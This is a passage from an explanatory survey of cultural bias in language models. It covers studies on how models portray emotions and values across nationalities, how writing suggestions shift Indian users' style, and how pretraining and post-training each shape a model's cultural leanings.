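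Much of this relates to how people see themselves. European Americans, who tend to see themselves as independent, usually feel more intensely when thinking about themselves than about their families. Americans of East Asian descent show the reverse. Brain imaging has found a similar difference. In a 2010 experiment, White and Latino teenagers could earn money for themselves or for their families. Both groups earned more for themselves, but reward-related regions in the White teenagers' brains responded more strongly to their own gains, while those in the Latino teenagers' brains responded at least as strongly to gains for the family.

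Psychologists call an emotion socially engaging if it binds people together and disengaging if it asserts the individual. Friendliness and closeness are engaging, and so are guilt and shame, because people who feel they have let others down usually try to repair the relationship. Pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration are disengaging because they concern a person's own goals. Parents teach children early which kind to favor. *Maternal Self-Construal, Maternal Socialization of Emotions and Child Emotion Regulation*, a study of Romanian mothers and toddlers, cites evidence that independence-oriented parents encourage children to express anger, while interdependence-oriented parents question whether the situation was really so frustrating.

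Latin American and East Asian cultures are both interdependent, but people in Latin America value open expression of emotion much more. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* links this openness to *simpatía*, an ideal of warmth and easygoing politeness that keeps relationships harmonious. A model that treated the West as expressive and the rest of the world as reserved would misrepresent Mexico.

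### Six models as Americans, Mexicans and Chileans

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce these differences when a prompt names a nationality. It compared the models with 598 people whom Cristina Salvador, a co-author, had surveyed in an earlier study: 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. The participants imagined telling friends and family about four situations: doing well in an exam, doing badly in one, and hearing that something good or bad had happened to people close to them. They rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions through gestures or facial expressions. Eight were the social emotions listed above, and the others were calm, happy, unhappy and elated.

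Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the opposite. But both groups expressed friendliness and closeness more than pride and self-esteem, and both expressed anger and frustration more than guilt and shame. The European Americans' overall pattern must therefore come from the unpleasant emotions, because they expressed anger and frustration much more than guilt and shame.

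The team gave the same questions to six models, using personas that matched the human study's recruitment criteria, such as being a white American born and living in the United States. Prompts for the Mexican and Chilean personas were in Spanish, as the human questionnaires had been. Each prompt asked about one emotion in one situation, and the team ran it 190 times for each persona, collecting a total of 164,160 answers.

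Every model had both groups express engaging emotions, such as friendliness and closeness, more than disengaging ones, such as pride and self-esteem. This matches what Latin Americans reported, but not what European Americans did. All the models but Qwen also had the European American persona express engaging emotions more strongly than the Latin American ones, the reverse of what people reported. Among people, friendliness and closeness exceed pride and self-esteem by less in the United States than in Mexico and Chile, but in five of the six models the gap was largest for the United States. After succeeding in an exam, people express more pride and self-esteem than friendliness, especially European Americans, but Gemini and Qwen had the American persona express more friendliness and closeness.

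For each human finding, a model scored 1 if its answers differed significantly in the same direction, -1 if they differed significantly in the opposite direction, and 0 if they didn't differ significantly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say totals can range from -9 to 9, but they list only eight findings, and two of the published totals don't match the individual results.

| Model | Published score | Sum of the eight results | Published change when all prompts were in English |
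|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 3 | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2 | +4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| Phi 4 | 2 | 0 | +3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 3 | +1 |

A table in the paper also mislabels anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's definitions and discussion of the results use the standard labels.

Scores rose for all six models when the Mexican and Chilean personas received English prompts instead of Spanish ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the models know Latin American culture better in English than in Spanish. But the prompt language itself may have changed the ratings. In the main experiment, the Latin American personas differed from the American one in language as well as nationality, and Hu and colleagues had found that English prompts raise ratings of both excited and calm states compared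 with Chinese ones. If English also raises ratings compared with Spanish, switching to it would make the Latin American personas look more expressive without any cultural knowledge. Overall expressiveness was one of the two findings on which the models improved most, which fits this explanation.

The smallest gains may be due to chance. OpenAI's model accepts only its default temperature, yet it scored one point lower in a test of higher temperatures than in the main experiment. If it ran at the same setting both times, a one-point change is very weak evidence of a real difference.

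Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had the models choose directly between two emotions, or between two nationalities. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek chose the Latin American as the person who would express a given emotion more strongly between 74% and 86% of the time, though none had shown this difference in its ratings. Qwen had shown it, but now chose the Latin American only 2.4% of the time. A model's description of a group can therefore differ from how it plays a member of that group. The error about European Americans mostly remained in the new format, but was smaller. GPT and DeepSeek chose the engaging emotion for the American about 55% of the time, and Gemini chose it 45% of the time, which agrees with the human result.

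### Why more text didn't help

The European American persona got the central finding wrong in all six models, although a simple corpus account, in which a model portrays a group better the more text it has about them, predicts that this persona would be the most accurate. According to the mixture formula, naming a white American should give most of the weight to text by and about white Americans. The training text contains a great deal of it, so a lack of material can't explain the error, though it may explain OLMo's errors about food in Trinidad.

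The training text could still be the cause in another way. The questionnaire covers what people's faces and gestures show when they talk to friends and family. People seldom write about that, and what they do write may describe how one ought to behave. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the models' answers reflect how much European Americans generally value close relationships, rather than what they express. They also suspect post-training, which can reward a friendly manner. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

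The human benchmark also has limits. It consists of what 198 Americans said they would express, not what they were observed expressing. The Americans were on average over ten years older than the Mexicans and Chileans, though the original study found no systematic effect of age.

This is consistent with the evidence that models' default opinions resemble those of people in rich Western countries. Those studies mostly compared answers given without a persona, whereas here the models were playing an American. In Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms, models playing Americans also answered differently from surveyed Americans.

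### Answers that barely vary

The models' answers were also much more alike than people's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of response categories:

N_eff = exp( −Σ_i p_i ln p_i )

Here p_i is the share of answers that gave rating i. N_eff ranges from 1, when every answer is the same, to 6, when all six ratings are equally common. A model that answers 5 in 50% of its runs, 6 in 30% and 4 in 20% has an N_eff of 2.8.

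The models averaged 2.79 when they answered as European Americans, while European Americans themselves averaged 4.94. For Mexico and Chile, the models averaged 3.3 and 3.2, while people averaged 5.3. The models again did worst with European Americans, the group with the most training text. When the American persona had failed an exam, each model gave every pleasant social emotion the same rating in all 190 runs.

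Raising the temperature hardly widened the spread of ratings for most models. It had a much larger effect on Qwen's American persona, which had used only one or two ratings and gained 3.4 effective categories. But Qwen's agreement with the human findings fell by three points, so its answers became more varied without becoming more human. The models' ratings also resembled one another more than they resembled people's, with an average correlation of 0.72 between models and 0.47 with the human ratings.

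This comparison is somewhat unfair because the human spread comes from hundreds of people with different lives, while each model answered 190 times as the same barely described person. One Chilean who answered the same question 190 times would not vary much either. But the persona specifies only nationality and ethnicity, so a model that had matched the frequencies in varied human writing should fill in the rest differently from run to run. The narrow spread also affects the agreement scores, because when answers are nearly identical, even a tiny difference between two personas becomes statistically significant and counts as a full point.

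### Feelings in six countries

In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested which emotions models expect people to feel, rather than show. They wrote 400 questions without emotion words, such as how you would feel if you did not tip a waiter. At least five native speakers in each of six countries chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the most common choice became the country's answer. Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates agreed on 55% of the questions, as did Germany and the Emirates, while Germany and India agreed on only 29%.

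GPT-4's predictions often missed such differences even when the prompt named the country. Not tipping a waiter produced guilt in four countries and no particular emotion in Germany and the Emirates, but GPT-4 predicted guilt in all six. It also predicted anger everywhere at parents who arrange a marriage without asking, although most respondents in Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico chose "neutral".

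| Country named in the prompt | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, local language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, English | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | same | 57% | same |
| Mexico | 64% | 65% | 58% | 61% |
| United Arab Emirates | 55% | 48% | 48% | 54% |
| Ethiopia | 54% | 29% | 51% | 49% |
| Germany | 51% | 50% | 46% | 42% |
| India | 40% | 40% | 40% | 36% |

Accuracy does not follow the amount of text here either. It was higher for Mexico than for the United States, and GPT-4 did slightly worse on Germany than on Ethiopia when it read the questions in English. The models were no worse on Mexico in Spanish than in English, which conflicts with the later result for Latin American personas. One possible reason is that Belay and colleagues scored each country separately, so a general shift in ratings between languages couldn't distort a comparison between countries.

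The prompt's language alone was again a weak cue. Adding the country's name raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 points in Hindi but only 1 point in Spanish, and it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 9 points in Amharic.

The country answers call for some caution. The German answer for being accepted as a medical student is "neutral", which probably reflects how a handful of annotators used that label more than how Germans feel. "Neutral" was a common answer in Germany and the Emirates, so a model that often chose it would do well there regardless of what it knew about either country. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

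*Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which includes newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds that models predicted too many high-arousal emotions (activated states such as excitement or rage) and too few low-arousal ones (such as calm or gloom). In the text-only test, they under-predicted unpleasant low-arousal emotions for Japanese respondents by roughly 20%, even though Japanese is one of the best-represented languages on the web. With images added, GPT-4o leaned towards pleasant high-arousal emotions but Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards unpleasant ones, so excessive cheerfulness does not explain all of the errors.

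### The writer's country and the reader's

An account of an emotional event has a writer and a reader, who may come from different cultures. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) varied the two cultures independently. They took 350 accounts from each of 15 countries, all translated into English, from a collection in which students around the world had described times when they felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. Six models then read every account 15 times, once as a person from each country, and named the emotion that person would feel.

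The nationality of the persona GPT-4o adopted as a reader made little difference. Its accuracy averaged between 72% and 75% for every persona, but varied with the writer's country, from 62% for Chinese accounts to 80%. Reading as a Chinese person raised its accuracy on Chinese accounts to 67%, still below its average for any other country's accounts. In other cases, adopting a nationality similar to the writer's did not consistently help.

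Turdubaeva and Lee stress the low accuracy on accounts from China and Zambia, which they see as a disadvantage compared with most Western accounts. In their results, however, GPT-4o was more accurate on accounts from Malawi (80%), Honduras (79%) and India (78%) than on those from the United States (73%), and no more accurate on those from Sweden (69%) than on those from Zambia. Accuracy may depend more on how explicitly the students wrote and how well their accounts were translated than on how much text their country contributes to the corpus.

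The scoring can't show whether the personas are accurate, because an answer counts as correct if it names the emotion the writer reported. If a Swede felt guilt about an event that would make most Indians feel shame, a model that played an Indian reader well would lose a point. The models nearly always recognised joy, but guilt and shame were among the emotions they confused most often, along with anger and disgust. To test how well the models play readers from each country, researchers would need people there to read the same accounts.

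### What suggestions do to Indian writing

A model's register can also spread into people's own writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English: an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, and pieces on a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions. As these participants typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words to continue the sentence, which they could accept with one key.

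The instructions to GPT-4o named no culture. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival, and asking for American suggestions made no apparent difference. It switched to Indian suggestions once a participant typed something Indian. The mixture formula predicts both this default and the response to a cue, but an Indian writer had to supply the cue every time.

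About 53% of the Indian participants' text came from suggestions, compared with 42% of the Americans'. The researchers measured how similar the essays were by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. Average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everybody did. A simple classifier correctly identified which country an essay came from 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them.

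Some convergence is inevitable when one program writes half of everybody's text. Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who did not, to find out how far each group moved towards the other. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and part of the difference between them could arise because the Indians accepted more of the suggested text.

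The leave request is better evidence of a change in style, since it doesn't call for foods or festivals that would identify the writer's country. The classifier's accuracy on these emails fell from 82.9% to 60%. Of the 65 emails written with suggestions, 36 were by Indians, so always guessing "Indian" would have been 55% accurate. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because suggestions did not significantly reduce Indian writers' errors.

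There is less evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indians who saw suggestions named sushi as their favourite food and none of those without suggestions did, but Christmas was about equally popular in both groups. Without suggestions, 54% chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44% with them, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of 24 and 36.

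Suggestions changed Indians' descriptions even when they kept to Indian subjects. Without suggestions, one participant described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Lakshmi with the family, light earthen lamps and honour cows. An essay written with suggestions also mentioned lamps, along with fireworks, but called the festival a time of "happiness and warmth" and family gatherings. Without suggestions, biryani was described as made in the Malabar style with nutmeg and served with lemon pickle and date chutney. With suggestions, it was described as having "rich flavors and spices". If people publish such essays, later models will learn from them as examples of how Indians write about Diwali and biryani.

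## How much comes from the training text and how much from post-training?

Most of the models in the last three sections were finished chatbots, so their opinions, reasoning and emotional register could come from pretraining, post-training or both. If the training text is the main cause, base models should already show the same tendencies, and changing the text should change those tendencies. Models should also reproduce the groups best represented in the text most accurately.

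Comparing two finished models can't show how much of the difference between them comes from training text and how much from post-training. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) put 200 questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, and attributed the differences in their values to the regions where their training text originated. But the two companies also post-trained their models differently, which could have caused all of the differences.

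### The same models before and after

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine open models with 7 billion parameters each, including the base models Llama 2 and Mistral and seven chat models built from them. It used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions answered by people in the United States and six other countries to measure how closely each model's probabilities for the permitted answers matched the answers in each country. A score of 100% means the two distributions are identical.

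| Country | Llama 2, base: lead of the United States | Llama 2 Chat: lead of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | -2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The base model was closer to Nigerian opinion than to American or Jordanian opinion, and barely closer to American than to Jordanian. After post-training, all the models switched from agreeing more with Nigeria to agreeing more with the United States. Agreement with Germany, Australia and Brazil did not change much relative to agreement with the United States.

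This counts against the idea that the American lean is fully formed when pretraining ends. However, small base models are poor at answering multiple-choice questions and may spread their probability almost evenly over the options. A model that did this would most resemble the country whose answers are most evenly split, whatever text the model was trained on. Some of the shift may therefore come from the model learning to favor one option.

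A test of English dialects in the same study has a similar problem. The models read transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word, then tried to guess the word. The base models scored about the same for American, Indian and Nigerian players, but only because they nearly always failed. Llama 2 was correct about 5% of the time and Mistral about 8%. After one round of training on example answers, Mistral's accuracy rose by 29 percentage points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Post-training may have created this gap or exposed a difference in how well the base model already understood the three dialects.

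### Changing the text

Models trained on text from different periods clearly differ in what they know and how they write, but comparing cultures this cleanly is harder. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) cites a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which found that a model's cultural alignment depends partly on the mix of languages in its pretraining text.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which used ten survey questions to place models on a map of cultural values, reports results that don't fit this. AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic text, had no usable position on the map under the standard procedure and did not move towards Arab values under a more generous one. Three Qwen2.5 models, which a Chinese company trained heavily on Chinese text, all landed among the self-expression values typical of rich Western countries.

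The study attributes the result more to the questionnaire than to the training text, because researchers usually give models only ten questions, in English. That objection is reasonable, but if the questionnaire can't detect Arab or Chinese values in a model, it can't show that Arabic or Chinese text failed to instil them. AceGPT also began as an existing model, so its Arabic text added to whatever that model had already learned.

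*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) concludes that models reflect the values of their creators and suggests that these values enter mainly in post-training. It argues that developers are unlikely to have deliberately manipulated something as large and varied as web text. But a Chinese company can end up with a different corpus simply by collecting more Chinese pages.

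The models' scores also don't consistently differ by the developer's country. On one set of statements in English, the American Llama and the Chinese DeepSeek both scored 1.09 for long-term orientation (valuing future benefits over present ones), while the American GPT and the Chinese Qwen both scored 0.18.

### Are the best-represented groups reproduced best?

The amount of text about a culture predicts some kinds of knowledge. OLMo, for example, memorised more dishes for well-documented cultures. The amount of text is a worse predictor of how models portray people, since all six models in the study of social emotions got the central finding about European Americans wrong.

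The evidence from advice is mixed. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the individualist gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, as we would expect if the gap came from the training text, since Nigerians write little of the web. But Japan, one of the best-represented countries online, had a gap of 0.43 points in the other direction, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to traditional stereotypes. Even when there is a lot of text about a group, much of it can be outdated or stereotyped. These figures are weak evidence, though, because the audit's survey benchmark is doubtful.

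### What preference training leaves in place

Base models can also influence post-training. Many developers use a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They usually build it by training an existing language model on pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer somebody preferred. The model being post-trained then learns to produce answers that score highly.

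Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether reward models keep the values of the language models they are built on. They had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma scored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", relatively higher, while those built on Meta's Llama did so for words about individual achievement and choice, such as "success" and "freedom". In an earlier comparison of a Gemma and a Llama reward model that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the top answers were still variations of "Love" for Gemma and "Freedom" for Llama.

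The same difference appeared in the probabilities of the pretrained Gemma and Llama models, before any post-training. To find out how long it lasts, the team trained their own reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during roughly the first third of training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen favoured relationship words even more than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 pairs didn't close their gap with the Gemma or Llama reward models.

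This is good evidence that differences between base models can survive preference training. It is less clear that the differences are cultural. The contrast between valuing achievement and valuing relationships resembles the one between an independent and an interdependent self, but Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, and neither company has published enough about its corpus to show which text is responsible. The team's own reward models also started from versions of Llama and Gemma already trained to follow instructions, so the experiment measures only what survives the last part of post-training.

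### Example answers and preferences

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through this stage and the preference training after it. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

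The example answers had a large effect early in training. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points and did not make the model more neutral. In the sampled material on these topics, 72% of WildChat's was neutral and 67% of Alpaca's was supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions rather than to hold particular opinions.

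Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' positions very little. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets take much the same position and differ mostly in style, length or tone. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs that took opposite positions, one common training method raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already favoured it. A second method, which penalised departures from the earlier model more effectively, changed almost nothing.

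The study measures positions on political topics, not culture, and leaves the contribution of pretraining to future work. But it suggests that some models in the European survey may have given neutral answers because they learned to imitate an earlier chatbot that stayed neutral.

### How small preferences become near-certainties

The usual method of training on rewards seeks a high average reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities, divided by a number β. If training succeeds completely, the new probability of answer y to prompt x is

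p_new(y | x) = p_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here p_base is the probability before this stage of training, r is the reward and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker tie to the starting model. Some papers, including *Value Drifts*, multiply the penalty by β in their reward-training formula instead of dividing by it, so in those papers a larger β means a stronger tie.

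Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the reward model scores the majority answer 0.5 higher. With β at 1, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.65, which raises its probability to 79%. With β at 10, the factor is exp(5), or about 148.

| β | Majority answer, if its reward is 0.5 higher | Majority answer, if its reward is 0.5 lower |
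|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 86% | 46% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 1.5% |

The last column shows that post-training can also overturn the majority in the training text. This happens when β times the reward gap exceeds the logarithm of the starting odds, about 0.85 here. A weak preference can therefore reverse what the model learned from its corpus if post-training lets the model move far enough from its starting point.

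The gap of 0.5 can reflect only a mild preference among the people who label answers. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). Under that assumption, a gap of 0.5 means that 62% of people prefer the majority answer and 38% prefer the other. Pretraining would push a model to reproduce a split like that, but reward training with a large β nearly eliminates the minority answer.

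### Training a model towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether this narrowing affects only a model's default answers or also its steerability, meaning how faithfully it adopts a point of view when prompted to. They ran GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on almost 3,000 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. A question on individualism might ask whether to assess students on their own performance or their group's.

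The team trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, then tested it on questions it had not seen, including all those about work and family. They checked which answer it chose by default, whether it could answer from either side when instructed, and whether it could recognise which answer matched a described side. The Llama-3.1 results are averages over the 12 copies.

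| Measure | Before training | After training on one side's answers | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers of both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Training made the chosen side dominate the models' default answers, as intended, but the models also lost the ability to adopt the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they also couldn't identify the answer that matched the instruction, so refusal explains only a small share. Further training only on identifying the matching answer restored both abilities and mostly preserved the default. The models had apparently retained the other side's view, but the prompts used in this training closely resembled those telling the models which side to adopt, so practice with one may have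 directly improved the other.

The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. Dierking and colleagues had another model rate these answers from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning full agreement with the requested side. When they asked Llama to take the side opposed to its training, its average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still above the neutral score of 4. So models that almost never picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it. Much of the research on cultural values uses multiple-choice tests, which may exaggerate how much post-training removes.

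Results with reward training broadly followed the formula. Llama chose the trained side by default 52% of the time at a β of 5, 69% at 20 and 92% at 1,000. These values of β are much larger than those in the worked example, but only the product of β and the reward gap matters, and the gaps were often smaller, with medians between 0.08 and 0.50 even when every label favoured the same side.

To imitate disagreement among labellers, the team reversed the labels on a random 25% of the training questions. At the highest β, this minority had practically no influence on Llama's default, and the model chose the majority's side 93% of the time. With 45% reversed, it still did so 70% of the time.

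However, a model can have a narrow default and still be steerable. When GPT-4.1 mini was trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, the trained side dominated at every value of the method's β parameter. But the model still followed instructions for both sides on more than 80% of questions at a β of 0.5, compared with under 25% at a β of 20.

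Dierking and colleagues caution that their experiment isn't meant to describe deployed models, whose post-training usually combines many objectives and values. No company is known to train a chatbot on thousands of questions that all reward individualism. The results were also milder with real survey questions that divide American political or religious groups. On the political questions, Llama's ability to follow both sides fell from 46% to 31%, but its ability to recognise them rose from 13% to 33%.

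The team also propose a way to limit the narrowing. A developer would first have to choose how often each perspective should appear in answers to contested questions, and training would then penalise departures from that mix. In a small trial with a Llama model, this penalty moved the mix on one cultural dimension closer to its target while the model was learning to favour one side of a second dimension.

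### Who writes the examples, labels and rules

The labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human preferences, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI published their demographics, but Ryan and colleagues point out that the makers of most human-written preference datasets since then have not. The research dataset PRISM, which has contributors from 75 countries, is a partial exception.

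Many labels no longer come from people. Of the four preference-trained chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied, only Llama 2 Chat used human judgements. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for the other three, so its training influenced what they learned. The example answers can be even less varied. UltraChat, one collection of such examples, was 99.9% English. The collection for the Tülu models had 13% in other languages, apparently by accident, since its developers had meant to train an English-language assistant.

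The reward model used to train Starling, one of the four, ranked countries much as Americans do. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score different countries as answers. Its ranking correlated at 0.93 with the one American adults gave in a 2017 Gallup poll. Starling did not adopt this ranking, and its answers about countries stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral, probably because such questions were rare in its preference training. Preference labels seem to change a model's answers mainly on the kinds of question they cover and to leave the base model's tendencies in place elsewhere.

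Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In one common approach, a model judges answers against such rules, and developers then use its judgements as preferences in training. Anthropic's 2023 version of the constitution drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. It also included principles for choosing answers that people from non-Western cultures would be less likely to find harmful.

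Staff at two American companies wrote these documents, but readers can infer little about the documents' effect from that alone. A rule requiring respect for different traditions could widen a model's range of answers, or it could lead the model to give everyone the same cautious reply. Researchers can learn what a developer wanted from its published rules, but they would need to compare models trained with and without a rule to learn what it changed.

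### How far the two causes come apart

For a single question, the reward formula provides a way to divide the credit. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

log odds after = log odds before + β × reward gap

In the worked example, the starting model contributes 0.85. When β is 1, reward training contributes 0.5, or 37% of the total; when β is 10, it contributes 5, or 86%. So the share due to post-training depends on the question and on how hard the developer trained.

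Even this division is too simple, partly because it ignores supervised fine-tuning, which had the larger effect on opinions in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments. Christian and colleagues found that the reward gap may itself come partly from pretraining. Post-training can also affect later base models, which can pick up habits that earlier models acquired in post-training from the large amounts of chatbot-written text in some newer corpora.

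A cleaner test would be to pretrain models on two different corpora, then apply the same two kinds of post-training to each. Outsiders can't run this test on the leading commercial models, because the companies release neither their base models nor their corpora.

For now, missing facts are the easiest problem to trace to the corpus, since post-training on a small set of examples can't supply most of what the text left out. Post-training is the better-supported explanation for narrow default answers and a plausible one for the uniformly friendly tone of many chatbots. The Western lean in opinions probably comes from both the corpus and post-training. Ryan and colleagues' comparison suggests that post-training strengthened this lean considerably in small models from 2023, but how much it contributes in current commercial models is unknown.

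## Can a model take another culture's standpoint when asked?

A Western lean in a model's default answers would matter less if users could get another standpoint by asking for it. This depends on three abilities that are easy to confuse, though a model can have any one without the others. It may know that most Jordanians fast during Ramadan, answer a question about religion or divorce as Jordanians would, or quote prices in dinars without being told to when a user mentions living in Amman.

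Factual knowledge is the easiest to test, because the questions have right answers. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested regional knowledge in 91 languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best overall, but another model beat it in 36 of the languages. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared asking culture-specific questions in the local language with asking them in English translation. The local language worked better mainly for Chinese and French, and for models built in the region, such as Emirati models in Arabic. For most other languages, English was as good or better.

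### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country or culture. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested it for 107 countries and territories with five OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. They used the method described earlier to turn each model's answers to ten survey questions into a point on a map. One axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The farther a model's point is from a country's point, the worse the model matches that country.

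With no country named, GPT-4o was on average 2.42 units from each country. Naming the country reduced this distance to 1.57. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo improved by similar amounts, and the older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by less. But naming the country brought GPT-4o closer to only 71% of the countries, and some of the failures were large. The table shows one of the greatest successes and the five worst results.

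| Country or territory | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

GPT-4o's default answers were already so close to Finland's that prompting had little room to improve them. But telling it to answer as a Finn moved its answers much further away, about as far from real Finns' answers as its default answers are from the average country's. Its default resemblance to Finland apparently didn't come from information about what Finns think.

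Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested how closely eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, matched six countries on a 24-item questionnaire. The questionnaire is based on the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede and gives a population a score on each of six cultural dimensions. For each model and country, they added up the differences between the two sets of scores. Naming the country reduced the total difference across the eight models by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but increased it by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. Llama 3.1's scores moved away from the requested country's in five cases out of six. No model's scores came close to China's, although two of the eight models were Chinese.

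Every model that Luther and Brown told to answer as French scored closer to Americans than to the French. In total, the models were almost as close to Americans when answering as the French (909 points away) as when answering as Americans (892). These distances depend partly on a constant in each of Hofstede's formulas, which Luther and Brown set so that the middle of each scale was 50. Changing a constant would move all the models' scores by the same amount but leave the human scores unchanged, so another choice might make the French result look better or worse.

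Asking in the local language is an alternative to naming a country, but the evidence that it works is mixed. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the prompt's language can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. Tao and colleagues cite earlier evidence from 14 countries that this doesn't work well, and point out that using Arabic, Spanish or English doesn't identify which of many countries the user has in mind.

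### Letting software write the prompt

If results depend on the wording of a prompt, a program can search for a better one. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* used a tool called DSPy to do this for five open models. One model proposes instructions, and the model under test uses each one to answer the ten map questions for a set of training countries. The program keeps the instruction that produces the answers closest to the human ones. The researchers then measured the distance for countries they had left out of the search.

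| Model | No country named | Handwritten prompt | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The handwritten prompt, which told the model it was a citizen of the country, helped all five models. The best search method improved on that prompt for four of them but did worse for Llama 3.3. This method used a large model to propose instructions. When a very small model proposed them instead, the gains were mostly smaller or absent.

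The researchers left some countries out of the search but used all ten questions in it, so the resulting prompt may suit those questions without helping a model take another standpoint. In GPT-OSS 120B, the optimised prompt reduced the distance from Jordan by 4.29 but from the United States by only 0.14. Most of the reduction for Jordan came from answers moving away from self-expression values. An instruction that only pushed answers away from the Western default could bring a model closer to many countries without drawing on any knowledge of them.

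### Are the answers stereotypes?

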